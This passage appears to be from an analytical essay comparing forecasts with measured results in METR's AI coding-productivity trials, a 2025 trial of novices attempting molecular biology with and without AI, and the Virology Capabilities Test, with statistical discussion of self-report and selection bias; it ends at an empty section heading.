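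If Willison is right, the experts' mistake was to underestimate how long the tools take to learn. They predicted a large speedup even though METR's information sheet had understated the developers' experience with Cursor.

Another objection is that the trial was unusual, but METR had described the projects and the recruitment to the experts and asked them about this trial specifically. Becker agrees that it was unusual, and called the setting "extremely weird" in the Complex Systems interview. Few programmers know their code as well as the participants did, or work on projects as large and strict. The participants may also have been unusual because people who rely heavily on AI had a reason not to sign up for a trial that would take it away for half of their tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about programmers who are starting a new project or joining an unfamiliar one, and Becker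 and colleagues warn against applying it to them.

The tools have also improved since developers did most of the tasks, in February and March 2025. METR now thinks AI probably speeds such developers up more than it did then, although its follow-up trial gave only weak evidence of how much. An expert's prediction of a 39% speedup in early 2025 might have been right for a later year.

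## What developers predicted about their own speed with AI

The 16 developers in METR's early-2025 trial had worked on the code for years and had picked the tasks, and nearly all of them had used language models before. They expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Their forecasts were still closer to the result than those of the economists and machine-learning researchers, who lacked their knowledge of the code and tasks. Afterward, the developers believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

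### Two estimates for every task

Becker and colleagues asked each developer for a list of tasks with two time estimates for each. One was for doing the task without any AI tools, and the other was for doing it while using AI "to the best of your ability". Only then did METR assign each task to the AI group or the control group. The average estimates were:

| | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Expected saving |
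|---|---|---|---|
| 136 tasks in the AI group | 116 minutes | 87 minutes | 25% |
| 110 tasks in the control group | 106 minutes | 82 minutes | 23% |
| All 246 tasks | 112 minutes | 85 minutes | 24% |

The developers predicted their speed when making the best use of AI, but the trial measured their speed when AI was optional. They didn't use it in about 16% of the recordings that METR labeled from the AI group. Skipping AI on some tasks would pull the measured effect toward zero, but it couldn't turn a speedup into a slowdown.

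The estimates made after the trial are much cruder. In a final survey, each developer gave one number for how AI had changed their speed over the whole trial, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 meaning half as fast. METR averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks. The 24% comes from 246 pairs of estimates and the 20% from 16 general impressions, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that the developers had learned anything.

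The experts had predicted savings of 38% and 39%, so knowing the code and the people may have helped the developers a little.

### Why the work did not change their minds

A developer who fixes a bug with AI can't know how long the same fix would have taken without it. The closest comparison is the developer's estimate beforehand, and those estimates were often far off with or without AI. One participant, who maintains a JavaScript project of more than a million lines, expected to track down a slow test in 30 minutes and spent over four hours on it with AI. Without AI, the same developer fixed one bug in 6 minutes after estimating 20, and spent 90 minutes on another task after estimating 60. Looking back, the developer wondered whether the random assignment of tasks had just been unlucky.

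Developers couldn't reliably have told from careful records of their own work whether AI sped them up, either. Each completed about 15 tasks on average, a sixteenth of the trial's data, which gives a confidence interval about four times as wide as the full trial's on METR's logarithmic scale. If a typical developer's records showed no difference between tasks with AI and tasks without it, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly a 46% decrease in time to an 86% increase. Both the saving that the developers expected and the slowdown that METR measured are well inside that range.

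People don't usually judge their speed from records, and the prompting, waiting and checking seen in the screen recordings are easy to overlook. One developer spent the waits on Twitter. Another told METR they lost at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand. A function that appears in half a minute is more memorable than the time spent checking and redoing it, which is spread over many short periods.

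Developers may also judge how long a task took by how much effort it required. One developer said that he "didn't really think about some of the problems" when he had AI, and an hour of light supervision may well feel shorter than an hour of hard concentration.

The maintainer of the JavaScript project gives a similar explanation. Writing dozens of near-identical tests became a kind of game of getting the AI to do everything with as little help as possible, which was more fun than typing them out. The AI would write three or four good tests in a row, then do something bizarre, and the maintainer would have to start a new session and paste the instructions in again. On tasks without AI, the maintainer just wrote code. The maintainer recognized the wasted time only when rereading the notes from each task.

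That account was written after METR published the result, and its writer found the slowdown unsurprising in retrospect. Fischhoff's hindsight experiments are a reason to be careful with it, because a developer who had just read that AI saved 20% of the time could have gone through the same notes and picked out the runs where it helped.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of programmers at Microsoft, describes self-reports as the most common evidence on how AI affects developers' productivity, so METR's result matters beyond its own trial. People who accept more of the AI's suggestions also tend to report feeling more productive. METR's participants misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points even though they tracked their time on every task, and people answering workplace surveys have less information to judge from.

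### What the developers got right

The developers' forecasts were somewhat informative. Becker and colleagues found a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 for tasks in the AI group and 0.59 for those in the control group, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This mostly shows that developers could tell long tasks from short ones. It is little evidence of whether they understood AI's effect on their speed, because multiplying all the times by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. If every task took exactly twice as long as forecast, the correlation would be 1.

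A better test of the developers' forecasts is whether they knew which tasks AI would help with. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by how much time developers expected AI to save. The slowdown was smaller in the groups with larger expected savings, and AI didn't slow developers down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time. METR randomized the tasks regardless of these forecasts, so comparing work with and without AI within each group is fair. But the groups are small, and the pattern is suggestive at best.

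Ranking tasks correctly is a different skill from getting the average right. An invented example with three tasks:

| | Forecast change in time | Actual change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10% fall | 40% rise |
| Task B | 25% fall | 15% rise |
| Task C | 40% fall | none |
| Average | 25% fall | 18% rise |

This forecaster ranks the tasks correctly, but every forecast is wrong. Each forecast can be read as a general opinion of how good AI is, plus an adjustment for the task. The adjustments can be sound even when the general opinion is far too high. Developers know a lot that helps them make the adjustment, such as whether the task involves an unfamiliar library or code that few people understand. The general opinion is harder to check, for the reasons above.

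The developers could have used the ranking to avoid most of the slowdown, by using AI only where they expected to save at least a third of the time. They wouldn't have gained much, though. Even on the tasks where they were most hopeful, the evidence suggests only that AI didn't slow them down, which is far short of the saving they had forecast.

### A trial in which programmers guessed too low

Programmers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps, as they did in the web-server experiment in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Of the 95 freelancers who took part in 2022, 45 had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a fall of 55.8%. Afterward, the researchers asked the Copilot users how much it had helped. They also showed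 the control group a one-minute demonstration video and asked how much Copilot would have helped. The average estimate in each group was 35%.

Peng and colleagues correctly call the 35% estimate too low, but the size of the error depends on what the developers meant. If they meant 35% less time, they were about 21 percentage points too low. However, Peng and colleagues describe the answers as a 35% increase in productivity, which would mean only 26% less time. The measured increase in productivity was 126%, since the work went 2.26 times as fast.

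The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a 21% saving to an 89% saving, so it includes the participants' estimate on either reading. The measured effect may be higher than the true one, and later research gives some support to this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that every later extension to a broader population found a smaller benefit, and that the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found roughly half as much. But those studies involved different people and harder work, so they can't show that the 55.8% saving was wrong for freelancers writing a toy web server.

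The control group's answer is the most interesting part. These people had never used Copilot on the task, yet on average they guessed the same as those who had. METR's developers also gave nearly the same figure before the work as after it:

| | Estimate without having done the work with AI | Estimate after doing it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot experiment, 2022 | 35% gain | 35% gain | 55.8% less time |
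| METR's trial, early 2025 | 24% less time | 20% less time | 19% more time |

The measured effects range from finishing in less than half the time to taking a fifth longer, but developers' estimates of their speedup all fall between 20% and 35%. There are only two experiments, and they involved different tools and people, but the estimates look more like a common opinion about AI coding tools than observations of what happened. If so, programmers will underestimate how much AI helps on small, self-contained jobs, where it helps a lot, and overestimate it on large, old projects they know very well.

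Hardly any other research can test this idea, because researchers rarely measure AI's effect on programmers and also ask the same programmers to estimate it. METR knows of no field experiment besides its own that did both.

### How high expectations biased METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that so many developers had refused to work without AI that the results were unreliable. METR recorded developers' expectations in the first trial and could compare them with the result, but in the second, what developers expected from AI determined which developers and tasks METR measured.

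Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and between them they completed more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR estimates these changes in the time a task takes with AI:

| | Estimated change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% rise | 2% rise to 39% rise |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% fall | 38% fall to 9% rise |
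| Late 2025, new developers | 4% fall | 15% fall to 9% rise |

Taken at face value, the estimate for the returning developers is close to the 24% saving that the original group had forecast for early 2025. Their interval includes both that forecast and no effect. The new developers' interval excludes a saving of 24%. This is a little odd, because many of them worked on smaller and less mature projects, where the first trial suggested AI would help more. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

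The missing tasks are a bigger problem. Developers again listed their tasks before the random draw, so they could leave off any task they expected AI to speed up a lot and not risk having to do it without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had left out some tasks for this reason, though the share of tasks left out may be much smaller. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided listing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

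An invented example shows what this does to the result. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes an hour without AI:

| Kind of task | Number | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes in familiar code | 5 | 60 | 66 |
| Routine additions | 3 | 60 | 54 |
| Tedious jobs with unfamiliar tools | 2 | 60 | 15 |

All ten tasks take 600 minutes without AI and 522 with it, so AI saves 13%. Suppose the developer leaves the two tedious tasks out of the trial because she can't face doing them by hand. The other eight take 480 minutes without AI and 492 with it, so even a perfectly run trial of those eight would find that AI slows her down by 2.5%. Adding more developers who behave like her would not correct the error.

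If the developer had left out two tasks at random, the estimate would have been right on average. It is biased because she knows which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial's evidence that developers are fairly good at ranking their tasks by how much AI helps therefore supports METR's view that the second trial probably underestimates the benefit.

Some developers declined to take part in the trial. METR found that more of them than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. The trial therefore lacks the developers who expected the most from AI. It is less clear whether they would have gained the most, since enthusiasm for AI doesn't guarantee skill with it.

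Others joined but didn't finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one developer completed none of them. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, only the quicker ones remain in the control group, and AI looks less useful than it is. Time had also become harder to measure, because some developers now set an AI agent to work on one task and did something else until it finished. It isn't obvious how many minutes to count for that task.

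An independent reanalysis of the data METR released found that AI saved an average of 6% of the time across all the developers. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This is the same pattern as in the first trial, but the analyst tried several cutoffs, leaned toward one that made the difference large, and gave no confidence intervals. An hour is more than 12% of any task shorter than about eight hours, so most of the forecasts were probably too high even on the tasks where AI helped more.

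The same analyst tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a saving of about 20%. That figure rests on assumptions that are deliberately generous to AI. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the most favorable cases in the data. The calculation suggests how much selection could have changed the result, but its actual effect can't be calculated from the tasks that developers submitted.

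METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments to reduce this bias. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up if they might have to work without AI for the whole experiment.

### Estimates that no trial has checked

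When trials ran into difficulty, METR turned to a survey. From February to April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

METR asked about value because it suspects that speed exaggerates the benefit. An academic might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's output would have required 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic is working 3.9 times as fast. But nobody may have bothered to build these websites before, in which case the week's work is worth only slightly more. When METR asked about speed, the median answer was 3 times as fast.

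The respondents seem to believe their answers. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, although METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries. But two of METR's three questions about value should have produced about the same answer and didn't. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could see published work for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

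METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they learned from the first trial how easily people fool themselves. Alternatively, they may be overcorrecting, or doing work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

The sample isn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to do so. The survey is therefore weak evidence about programmers in general, even if every respondent judged their own work accurately.

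No trial can yet confirm or refute the three figures. The survey's estimate for March 2025 is close to what METR's developers, who were working that month, believed about AI. They expected it to save 24% of their time, which is the same as working 1.32 times as fast, but the trial measured a speed of 0.84 times. The survey's respondents did many other kinds of work, and AI may really have helped them by a factor of 1.3. But they were also estimating from memory, after a year of better tools.

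The closest evidence for March 2026 is the second trial, which has missing tasks. It also measured the time people took on tasks they had chosen in advance, so it leaves out any gain from using AI to take on more valuable work. The forecast for March 2027 was at least recorded in advance. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match their later opinions. If those opinions are inflated too, a forecast could match them and still be wrong.

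METR notes that surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments. Respondents may not be exaggerating as much as this gap suggests, because most of the experiments were done in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

Researchers can also estimate time savings from records of the work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, based on 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Dividing those estimates by the time people spent gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. This method costs much less than a trial and doesn't rely on the developers' own impressions. But the model's estimates are still guesses, and nobody checked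 them by doing the tasks without AI.

METR's most recent experiment, from November 2026, let everyone use AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best. The experiment had no group without AI, so it measured the gain from a better model but not how much faster either group was than it would have been without AI.

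## What forecasters predicted for the 2025 trial of beginners in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to do molecular biology without a teacher. About half had the internet but no AI, and the rest also had the best AI models of the time. The median forecaster expected 12% of the beginners to complete the three main tasks without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% completed them without AI and 5.2% with it.

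METR's experts had only one quantity to misjudge, the speedup. Here a forecaster could overrate the beginners, the AI, or both.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong and colleagues recruited people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, usually in science or engineering. They came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find their own methods, work out which materials to request, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

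The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Two other tasks covered handling tiny volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The tasks were separate exercises with low-risk materials, so nobody built a dangerous virus. The main result was based on whether a participant completed all three core tasks, because someone who failed any of them couldn't make a virus from its genetic sequence.

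The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The control group could watch videos and read textbooks and forums, but couldn't post questions. Four of its 76 members later reported using AI during the study, but leaving them out doesn't change the conclusions.

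The success rates were:

| | With AI (77 people) | Without AI (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Handling tiny volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a p-value of 0.059, but the test was one-sided. It checked only for a benefit from AI, which makes a benefit easier to detect. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference is larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues made several comparisons and didn't correct for that. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

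People with AI tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because people who are ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. In a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

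Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing the results. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, but the best guess from all the evidence is still that AI helped a little.

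The main result, in which the AI group did slightly worse, comes from nine people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial by the nonprofit that ran it, says that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. The nine may also have been unusually able. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. At least four did with AI and five without it, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed at everything. The main result may therefore depend mostly on a few participants who needed little help, while the results for individual tasks give a better idea of what AI did for the others.

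### What the three groups of forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts, with the gain and the risk ratio that the medians imply, were:

| | Without AI | With AI | Implied gain | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
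| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their forecasts were the furthest off. None of them was among the most accurate fifth of respondents, which consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This does not establish that forecasting practice matters more than knowledge of the subject, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between groups were not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's, the p-value was 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the control group. When they compared superforecasters with all the other experts, the p-values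 were 0.239 and 0.727.

These tests compare means, whereas the published forecasts are medians, so a few extreme answers could hide a real difference between typical members of the groups. Parry and colleagues therefore also resampled their respondents repeatedly to see how often the medians came out in the same order. Superforecasters had the lowest median, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems generous if nearly a quarter of the samples may have come out differently.

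Even if the ranking of the forecasters were perfectly stable, it would be based on one trial in which almost everybody failed. Forecasters who habitually give low numbers would do well in such a trial whether or not they understood it. If the tasks had turned out to be easy, the virologists might have come first. Nobody can tell from this survey whether the superforecasters understood beginners and chatbots better or were just more cautious.

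### Overrating the beginners and overrating the AI

The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, which is 21.8 percentage points above the measured rate. Part of that has nothing to do with AI. Forecasters also overestimated the control group, by 5.4 points, and would have been too high by that much for the AI group even if they had predicted the gain perfectly. The other 16.4 points are the difference between the 15-point gain they expected and the 1.4-point loss that the trial measured. The same calculation for each group gives:

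| | Total error for the AI group | From overrating beginners | From overrating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10.8 points | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| Virologists | 34.8 points | 23.4 | 11.4 |
| All 77 forecasters | 21.8 points | 5.4 | 16.4 |

The superforecasters and the virologists were roughly equally wrong about AI. They differed almost entirely in how many beginners they expected to succeed with only the internet. The superforecasters were almost exactly right about this, while the virologists predicted more than four times the actual number.

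The virologists knew the work best, yet they thought it so easy for beginners. This may be because they mostly see beginners who have a supervisor beside them, whereas the participants in this trial had nobody to ask. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and their planning assumptions were also high, exceeding the median forecast for both groups. According to METR's essay on the trial, what beginners can do without AI had been a major point of disagreement among experts.

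The virologists' forecasts were the most accurate when measured as the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. Their medians imply a ratio of about 1.3, which is closer to the measured 0.79 than the superforecasters' 2.0 and almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks from the combined data. This may reflect the virologists' expertise, or it may be because someone who expects 30% to succeed without AI has less room to predict a doubling than someone who expects 8%.

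The predicted gain is larger for all 77 forecasters (15 points) than for the superforecasters (8) or the virologists (10). This may be because the biosecurity experts expected the most from AI, or it may be a side effect of comparing medians.

### Which of the errors could be chance

Very few people succeeded, so some of the forecasts might be right about beginners in general and wrong only about these 153. For each forecast, it is possible to calculate how many people should have succeeded, and how often chance would produce a number as low as the one in the trial:

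| Forecast | Expected successes | Actual successes | Chance of so few if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, without AI: 12% | 9 of 76 | 5 | 9% |
| All forecasters, with AI: 27% | 21 of 77 | 4 | below 0.001% |
| Superforecasters, without AI: 8% | 6 of 76 | 5 | 43% |
| Superforecasters, with AI: 16% | 12 of 77 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Virologists, without AI: 30% | 23 of 76 | 5 | below 0.001% |
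| Virologists, with AI: 40% | 31 of 77 | 4 | below 0.001% |

The median forecast for the control group could still be right. If 12% of such beginners can do the three tasks with the internet alone, a trial of this size would find five or fewer successes about one time in eleven. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the forecast of 27% for the AI group and the group's actual result, and even the superforecasters' 16% is hard to reconcile with that result.

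The way Hong and colleagues counted successes explains little of the gap between the forecasts and the results. They treated people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, which forecasters might not have allowed for. But among the 64 people in each group who attended regularly, only 6.3% succeeded with AI and 7.8% without it. After the study ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, Hong and colleagues also lowered the pass mark for virus production. This can only have raised the success rates, bringing them closer to the forecasts.

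The forecasts of the gain from AI are harder to judge. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. The predicted gain of 15 points is far above that range, while the superforecasters' prediction of 8 points and the virologists' prediction of 10 are slightly above it.

As a risk ratio, however, the overall forecast is consistent with the trial. The medians imply a ratio of 2.25, and the trial's interval is 0.24 to 2.62. The combined data don't exclude 2.25 either, because the interval for the core tasks goes up to 2.35. If the true success rates were 4% without AI and 9% with it, AI would more than double a beginner's chances, as forecasters expected. The expected result in a trial of this size would then be about three successes without AI and seven with it. Getting five without AI and four with it would be unlucky but not extraordinary.

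The forecasters were wrong about how many beginners would succeed with AI and how many extra people it would get through all three tasks. They may have been right that AI roughly doubles a small chance of success. Both the number of extra people and the multiplier matter for assessing the risk of misuse, because doubling a tiny number of capable people matters less now than it would if the tasks became easier for everyone.

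The figure of 2.25 is also a ratio of two medians and, like a difference between medians, it can misrepresent what the forecasters expected. Three invented forecasters can produce exactly the same medians as the real 77:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5% | 27% | 22 points | 5.4 |
| Forecaster B | 12% | 15% | 3 points | 1.25 |
| Forecaster C | 40% | 44% | 4 points | 1.1 |
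| Median of the column | 12% | 27% | 4 points | 1.25 |

Two of these three people expect AI to help very little, and their forecasts of the gain are inside the trial's interval. The real forecasters probably did expect a substantial gain, because Active Site and METR both report that the result surprised many experts. But calculating how large a gain the typical forecaster expected, and so how wrong that person was about AI, requires each forecaster's pair of answers, not just the medians.

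### How the participants changed their minds

Hong and colleagues also asked the participants about AI in the second and eighth weeks. Those with AI said how much it was helping them, and those without it said how much it would have helped. The questions covered how confident they were of succeeding, how soon they would succeed and how many attempts they would need.

Over those weeks, the people without AI came to believe it would have helped them more, while the people with AI came to believe it was helping them less. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the AI users didn't lower their opinion of it simply because they were having a worse time.

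The developers in the coding trial had much the same opinion of AI after the work as before it. In the laboratory, people who used AI did revise their opinion. One reason may be that a laboratory gives clearer feedback. A developer who spends an hour cleaning up AI-written code still ends up with working code and can credit the AI for it. A beginner who follows a chatbot's advice and finds dead cells in the morning has less to credit it with. (A beginner also can't easily tell whether the advice or the beginner's own hands were to blame.)

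The AI users' new opinion may not have been more accurate. They did better than the control group at four of the five tasks and were ahead at nearly every intermediate step. Like the developers, they couldn't see how they would have done without AI. They may have been comparing it with their high hopes in June, and it could have fallen short of those and still helped somewhat.

The people without AI got no new evidence about it, since they weren't using it. Several weeks of difficult work and repeated failure may have made AI look better to them. The opinions of users and non-users moved in opposite directions, unlike in the Copilot experiment, where the two groups agreed on average.

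None of these answers is strictly a forecast. The participants gave the first set after they had started the laboratory work, so the AI users already had some experience of how well the models performed. Their opinions may have started to fall by then.

### Why AI helped so little

Before the trial, many people expected laboratory work to be hard for AI to teach because so much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and watching and can hardly put into words. It fits this explanation that both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how an experienced person holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like, and the control group had the same videos.

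The results for the separate tasks don't fit well with the idea that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, which would imply that AI helps more with planning than with manual work. The evidence that AI helped is strongest for cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill and on judging cells by eye. More than half of the control group also succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues hadn't expected. AI was least useful in molecular cloning, much of which is planning that people do at a computer.

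Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found in the chat records that the models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong answers about cloning, including which materials to request. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner than the control group but was no more likely to request the right materials.

A later study strengthens this explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on work by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, who reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the cloning task. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people then succeeded. That made it look as if nearly everybody had planned the work correctly and then failed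 to carry it out.

But many of the 56 had asked for a range of materials that happened to include the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Only 29 of the 60 had chosen a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The other 31 would have failed however skilled they were with their hands. Of the 29, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 20% of all 60.

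If all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is generous, because people who planned well were probably more capable at the bench too. The recount also covers only the AI group. People without AI presumably made mistakes at this stage too, so the recount doesn't show that they chose any better.

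Better advice on cloning alone wouldn't have made the forecasts right. Only 14 of the 77 people with AI succeeded at virus production. If all 14 had also succeeded at cloning, the success rate for all three tasks would have been 18%, still well below 27%. The rate could have been a little higher if people had used the time they saved on cloning for virus production.

The models' mistakes probably did more harm because the users were beginners. Experts write most of the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical language and supplying the relevant details. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners don't know which details matter, can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and don't know what to ask next. An expert might have caught the bad advice about cloning at once. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the records, but the trial included no experts, so nobody has tested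 whether experts would have gained more from the same models.

Or the participants may have used the models badly. According to METR's essay, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out what has gone wrong. Some people hardly used AI at all. Four hours of training may not be much preparation for eight weeks of work, and someone with a serious purpose would have longer to practice.

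Hong and colleagues looked for evidence of this but found none. People who used AI more or uploaded more images weren't clearly more successful at cell culture. But this is only weak evidence against the explanation. The data would still fit a doubling of the odds of success with each standard step up in usage, and people who were struggling may have turned to AI more often, which would hide a benefit. The amount people used AI also doesn't measure how well they used it.

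Finally, eight weeks may have been too short. People with AI got further through most tasks, and some might have finished with more time. This explanation fits virus production less well, because the two groups reached the intermediate goal at almost the same rate (13.0% with AI and 13.2% without), and there was no large group of AI users close to finishing.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions for the next trial. As models improve, the benefit to beginners will grow only slowly if the obstacle was a lack of manual skill, but could grow quickly if it was wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

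The forecasters expect very little change. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them answered a second one, knowing the result and each other's forecasts. Most lowered their predictions for a repeat of the trial with newer models, and many also lowered their estimates of biological risk. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. This close agreement is surprising because the first result came from so few successes. If the true rate were 7%, the measured rate among another 77 people could fall anywhere from about 1% to 13% by chance.

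## When experts expected AI to match virologists on a troubleshooting test

The forecasters in the laboratory trial expected too much of AI. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a similar mix of people when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The median answer was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

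### Who answered, and what they had to predict

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Williams and colleagues recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 knew only biosecurity, and 8 only laboratory biology. More than three quarters had a doctorate. They came from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks, a consortium of engineering biologists, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Only the workshops would have attracted people for their interest in AI, so most of the experts probably knew far more about biology than about how quickly language models improve.

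Williams and colleagues described thirteen things that AI might become able to do. They asked when AI would be able to do them and how much they would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They describe the VCT forecasts as being about "when AI will outperform the top-performing team out of five teams of virologists", but they report that o3 can "match" such a group. A tie would count as matching but not as outperforming, which would matter if the forecasts had been wrong by only a few weeks.

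### What the VCT measures

A VCT question describes a situation in a virology laboratory, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

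SecureBio gave each virologist only questions about methods they had named as a specialty. The virologists averaged 22.1% with internet access, while o3 scored 43.8%.

These two figures aren't quite comparable, because o3 answered the whole test and each virologist answered only part of it. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

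The virologists' score of 22.1% doesn't measure how often they solve problems at work, where they can ask a colleague or run another experiment. The correct answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, and someone who has learned one laboratory's version of a technique may not know what specialists elsewhere would recommend. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have learned from the papers, forum posts and patents of hundreds of specialists, which helps them identify the consensus. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, as SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer.

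### One virologist against the best of five teams

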